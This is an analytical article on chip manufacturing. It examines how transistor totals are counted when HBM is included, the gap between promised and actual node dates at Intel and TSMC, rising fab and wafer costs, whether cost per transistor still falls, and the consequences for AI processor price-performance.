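Counting memory greatly increases the number of transistors in a package. HBM uses about one transistor for each bit it stores, and a gigabyte is eight billion bits, so 125 gigabytes contain about a trillion transistors. A package with 192 gigabytes has more than 1.5 trillion in its memory. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* gives 2.5 trillion for the 288 gigabytes in Rubin, over seven times as many as in its processor chips.

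Nvidia has used the larger count in public. Huang said the Vera Rubin "superchip", a board with three packages, has six trillion transistors. The two Rubin processors and their HBM have 5.7 trillion, and the Vera processor adds 227 billion, for a total of 5.9 trillion. The board's 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory would have added another 12 trillion, so Nvidia must have left it out. PC Gamer was puzzled that a board with three packages was presented this way, and guessed in *Nvidia's new six-trillion transistor Vera Rubin 'superchip' for AI* that Nvidia had included all the board's memory.

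Intel can't fairly claim success by counting the transistors in HBM. Ponte Vecchio, the starting point for the target, carried 128 gigabytes of HBM, so it had already passed a trillion transistors by that count. The goal only makes sense if HBM is excluded from the counts for both Ponte Vecchio and the product meant to reach the target.

Cerebras, an American company, passed a trillion transistors by leaving the wafer whole. Its WSE-3 is a single processor with four trillion transistors, R&D World reports. Many of these are also in memory, but it is fast memory built into the processor, which the usual counts for Nvidia and AMD chips include too. The WSE-3 needs specialised software, and racks of ordinary graphics processors still do most AI training. If the WSE-3 counts as one package, the industry reached a trillion transistors long before 2030.

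However the transistors are counted, a total of one trillion describes the size of a product, not its density or cost. A package with ten Blackwell chips uses five times as much compute silicon as one with two, so the same supply of wafers is enough for a fifth as many packages. Tom's Hardware expects packages with 24 stacked compute chips to cost about ten times as much as high-end packages from the mid-2020s.

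## Missed dates and rising costs

Node names and density figures are hard for an outsider to check, but dates are easier. The table compares what Intel and TSMC promised for recent nodes with what happened.

| Node | Promised for | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel 10 nm | 2016 | Volume production in 2019 |
| Intel 20A | 2024 | Cancelled in September 2024 |
| Intel 18A | Early 2025, later moved up to late 2024 | First processors at the end of 2025 |
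| Intel 14A | 2028 | Not yet due |
| TSMC N2 | 2025 | Volume production in late 2025 |
| TSMC A16 | 2026 | Volume production now expected in 2027 |
| TSMC A14 | 2028 | Not yet due, date unchanged |

### Intel: from 10 nm to 14A

In July 2015, Krzanich conceded that the doubling had slowed and postponed 10 nm to the second half of 2017. The process then took another two years, and TSMC took the lead in the meantime. Intel had tried to raise density about 2.7-fold in a single node, using older printing machines and repeated exposures, and could not get enough working chips.

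Gelsinger promised in 2021 to catch up by completing five nodes in four years. The fourth, 20A, was supposed to introduce nanosheets and backside power delivery. Intel cancelled it before it reached customers and moved the engineers to 18A, so 18A became Intel's first commercial node with either technology. The first 18A processors, for laptops, went on general sale in January 2026.

Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, has since explained part of the delay. He told an investor conference in June that Intel had taken too big a step with 18A, according to TechNews' *英特爾承認太快推 Intel 18A 超出能力範圍，但 Intel 14A 因此得益進度順利* (2026). The company changed its approach, first stabilising transistor performance and then improving yield month by month. Taking too big a step would explain the 10 nm delay equally well, which suggests that Intel didn't learn from it.

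Yields on Intel's 18A process have improved greatly. In August 2025 Reuters reported that only about 10% of the new 18A laptop chips met Intel's specifications, though Zinsner said the true figure was higher. Press reports in November 2026 put the yield at 70%. But yield depends on chip size. If 70% of 100-square-millimetre chips work and defects fall at random, only about 6% of 800-square-millimetre chips would be free of defects, because all eight 100-square-millimetre sections would have to work (0.7 to the eighth power). More of the large chips would be saleable, since designers can switch off faulty parts. Still, a 70% yield on laptop chips would not show that 18A is ready for the largest AI processors.

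Intel's chief executive, Tan, also said in November 2026 that the company had just signed its first outside customer for 18A. Intel's technology chief later specified that the customer would use 18A-P. Stan (2026) points out in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* that the Japanese chip designer Socionext had already announced in August that it would use 18A-P, and that Intel did not explain the discrepancy. Microsoft had said in 2024 that it would make a chip on 18A. Perhaps the new deal is the first firm order for volume production, but Intel has named neither the customer nor the quantity. Reports that Apple will use 18A-P for Mac chips remain unconfirmed. By comparison, TSMC had received about 25 finished designs for its 2-nanometre process by May 2026 and was working on more than 70 others, according to Chang and Chao.

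A year after Tan threatened to drop 14A, Intel committed to producing it in volume in 2028. According to TechNews, Zinsner said in June that 14A was on schedule, with better performance and yield than 18A had at the same stage. That is encouraging, but 18A is a low standard because it was late. Intel has also misjudged how much capacity it would need. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that the company cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity.

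### TSMC: dates kept, at longer intervals

TSMC's record is much better. N2 entered high-volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC had planned to start that year. Customers can infer little about supply from a start date, though. N2 brought in only 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third.

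TSMC (2025) announced A14 for 2028, and the date has not changed. TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, repeated it in July and October 2026, with risk production to start in 2027. By July, test chips had reached nearly 90% of target performance, and a 256-megabit test memory had a yield of nearly 90%.

A16 is harder to judge because TSMC executives have given different dates for it. TSMC (2024) promised production in 2026. In May 2026 a vice president said production was on track for the second half of the year, and 李's *专为AI高性能计算设计，台积电1.6nm级A16工艺目标Q4量产* cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report of volume production in the fourth quarter. The technical summary from the VLSI Symposium gives the same quarter. But Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) lists A16 under 2027. It quotes Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, as saying that "A16 will be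 ready for production in 2026", but he added that the actual ramp depends on customers and that TSMC expects volume production to begin in 2027.

Zhang's statement deserves the most weight because it is the only one that distinguishes a process being ready from its being in regular use. TSMC can say it kept its promise if the process is ready by the end of December, but anyone who took the 2024 announcement as the date when they could buy chips in quantity will wait about a year longer. Blaming customers for the delay is convenient for TSMC but also plausible, since a fab can't start volume production of a chip before its design is finished.

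TSMC's good record is also partly due to a slower schedule. N3 began its ramp in late 2022 and N2 in late 2025, and A14 is due in 2028, so major nodes now arrive about three years apart. In July, in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that developing a technology such as A14, building the capacity and ramping it up "now takes five to seven years", though elsewhere in the call he said "about five years". He had reason to stress the difficulty, because analysts were asking him about new competitors. But his estimate agrees with the figures SemiWiki quotes him giving in April, which were two to three years to build a fab and one to two more to ramp it up, excluding development.

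With such lead times, imec's later dates can be tested early. For the A7 node to arrive in 2033, a manufacturer has to begin serious work on it between 2026 and 2028. The long lead times also mean that chipmakers have to build for demand they can only guess at. Wei said, "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth," although he believed what each customer told him about its needs.

### Fabs, machines and wafers

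Gelsinger told his MIT audience in 2023 that the cost of a modern fab had risen from about $10 billion to about $20 billion in seven or eight years. Later that year, the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) estimated that a 2-nanometre fab producing 50,000 wafers a month would cost $28 billion, compared with $20 billion for a 3-nanometre fab with the same capacity.

TSMC does not publish a price per fab, but its plans for Arizona allow a rough check. In July it added $100 billion to its investment there, which Wei said would pay for probably four or more fabs, including packaging plants. That averages at most $25 billion per fab, close to the IBS figure.

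A fab making 50,000 wafers a month produces three million in five years. Spread over those wafers, the newer fab's $28 billion cost comes to about $9,300 each, and the older fab's $20 billion comes to about $6,700. The newer fab therefore adds roughly $2,700 to the cost of each wafer, before staff, chemicals and electricity. The real difference is somewhat smaller because buildings last longer than five years. Wafers become far cheaper to make once the equipment is fully depreciated. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in April that the margins on fully depreciated nodes are "generally very high". N3 was due to reach the company's average margin only in the second half of 2026, nearly four years after its launch.

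Printing machines add to the cost. Press reports put a High-NA EUV machine at around $380 million, nearly twice the price of a standard one. Zhang called it "very, very expensive" when he explained why TSMC could do without it through 2029. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that Wei has since said TSMC plans to adopt High-NA in 2030, when he expects its cost to suit volume production. Larger masks are to follow in 2031, which would help with the machine's small exposure area.

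The next table separates what companies have stated from what outsiders have estimated.

| Item | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC capital budget, 2026 | $60–64 billion | Official |
| TSMC capital spending, 2027 | $75–90 billion | Analysts' forecasts |
| TSMC research spending, 2025 | NT$246 billion, up 21% in a year | Official |
| Modern fab, 2023 | About $20 billion | Gelsinger's round figure |
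| 2-nanometre fab | $28 billion | Consultancy estimate |
| High-NA EUV machine | About $380 million | Press estimate |
| N2 wafer | About $30,000 | Press and consultancy estimate |

Most of the rise in TSMC's capital budget, which stood at $52–56 billion at the start of the year, pays for more capacity, so the rise is poor evidence that chips are getting more expensive to make. According to the company's forecasts, it will spend about 35% of its 2026 revenue on fabs and equipment, and that revenue is growing by about 44%.

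Wafer prices are the least certain figures here, because TSMC negotiates them privately. IBS put the price of an N2 wafer at $30,000 and an N3 wafer at $20,000. According to other press reports from late 2025, N2 wafers cost only 10 to 20% more than those made on the newer versions of N3. Taiwanese newspapers also reported that TSMC planned to raise the prices of its advanced nodes by roughly 3 to 10% every year from 2026 to 2029. Wei has not confirmed any figures. When an analyst asked about pricing in July, he said that TSMC would not suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold, as memory makers had been able to do, because its customers could not survive it.

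### Does a transistor still get cheaper?

The price of a wafer matters less to a customer than what comes out of it. The relation is:

**cost per transistor = wafer price ÷ (usable area × density × yield)**

Suppose that an N2 wafer costs $30,000 and has 60,000 square millimetres of usable area. At 236 million transistors per square millimetre and a yield of 80%, it provides about 11.3 trillion working transistors, so a billion of them cost $2.65. (Real chips are less dense than this, so the true figure is higher, but the comparison between nodes still works.)

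A14 is about 20% denser. At the same yield, each transistor becomes cheaper only if the wafer price rises by less than 20%, to below $36,000 in this example. At $33,000 per wafer, the price of a billion transistors would fall by 8%, to $2.43. At $40,000, it would rise by 11%, to $2.94.

Equal yield is a generous assumption for a new node. If A14 starts at 70% yield while N2 has matured to 90%, the lost chips outweigh the extra density, and an A14 wafer would have to cost 7% less than an N2 wafer to match its cost per transistor. Customers who move early therefore tend to pay more per transistor than those who wait.

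By the same formula, whether a transistor costs more on N2 than on N3 depends on which wafer prices are used. N2 is a little over 15% denser than N3. With the IBS prices, which rise by 50%, a transistor costs about 30% more on N2. If the wafer costs only 10% more, a transistor is about 4% cheaper, and if it costs 20% more, about 4% more expensive. On these lower estimates, the cost per transistor has hardly changed in three years.

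Most independent observers think the cost per transistor has stopped falling. Milind Shah, an engineer at Google, presented an analysis in 2023 in which it had been flat since the 28-nanometre node of the early 2010s. Horowitz and Gelsinger say much the same. TSMC, however, writes in its annual report for 2025 that A14 offers significant improvements in "speed, power, density and cost" over its 2-nanometre technology. The company doesn't say what kind of cost it means or who would benefit. It may well be right about its own costs once yields mature, but its customers could still pay more.

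TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs, rose from 46% in 2019 to 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026. A wafer that costs $10,000 to make would sell for about $18,500 at the 2019 margin and about $31,000 at the 2026 margin. These margins are averages over all nodes, and N2's is still below average, but they suggest that flat transistor prices are partly a result of weak competition. If Intel became a credible alternative, prices could fall even without further technical progress.

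Chipmakers reply that customers are also paying for lower power use and higher speed. TSMC promises that A14 will use 25 to 30% less power than N2 at the same speed, or run 10 to 15% faster at the same power. An AI processor in a data centre might draw one kilowatt and contain two chips of the largest printable size. About 60 such chips fit on a wafer, so at $30,000 per wafer the two cost $1,000 before losses to defects. A wafer price 50% higher would add $500. If the full power saving of 25 to 30% applied to the whole processor, five years of continuous use at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would save the owner about $900 to $1,050 in electricity, which is more than the added $500, even though each transistor had become more expensive.

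The owner of a phone saves almost nothing this way, so TSMC has split its roadmap. According to Tom's Hardware, phones and other consumer devices get a new node every year, with small changes that let customers reuse their designs, while AI chips get a larger step every two years, at higher cost. The small steps may be cheaper per transistor. A13 fits about 6% more transistors onto a wafer than A14 with little redesign, so it pays off if the wafer price rises by less than 6%. A16's density gain is also small, and it needs extra processing on the back of the wafer. It will probably make transistors more expensive, and customers will buy it for the power savings.

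### What this means for AI hardware

The price of AI computing has kept falling although the price of transistors has not. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the performance per dollar of AI processors improved by about 30% a year for calculations in any given number format, doubling every 2.6 years. Shorter number formats bring a further gain, because a chip can do more calculations at once when each number uses fewer bits. Epoch found that AI processors were on average about ten times as fast with specialised 16-bit circuits as with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

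Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave a breakdown at the Hot Chips conference in 2023. He attributed a thousandfold gain in the performance of a single Nvidia chip over about ten years to four sources:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 |
| More complex instructions, which do more work per step | 12.5 |
| Newer nodes, from 28 nm to 5 nm | 2.5 |
| Skipping calculations with zeros | 2 |

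On a logarithmic scale, new nodes supplied only about 13% of the improvement. But Dally measured performance per chip, and the chips became much more expensive over the period, so the gain per dollar was smaller. His breakdown also understates the nodes' contribution. Nvidia's largest chip had 7.1 billion transistors in 2012 and 80 billion in 2022. The circuits that carry out the complex instructions are built from those extra transistors, which would not have fit on the chip without denser nodes.

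Higher wafer prices alone are unlikely to stop AI hardware from improving. In 2024, Nvidia's chief executive expected its Blackwell processors to sell for $30,000 to $40,000 each. If two large chips cost $1,000 at N2 prices, or $2,000 when half of them fail, doubling the wafer price would add only 3 to 7% to the price of such a processor. Changes in memory prices and Nvidia's own margin could raise or lower the price much more. Wei told analysts in July that he envied a memory company's gross margin of 86%.

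A more serious limit is how much shorter number formats can get. Nvidia's recent processors already calculate with 4-bit numbers, and a number needs at least one bit, so at most two halvings remain. Each would reduce accuracy. As these gains run out, performance per dollar will depend more on better chip design and on transistors that use less energy, because transistors are no longer getting cheaper.
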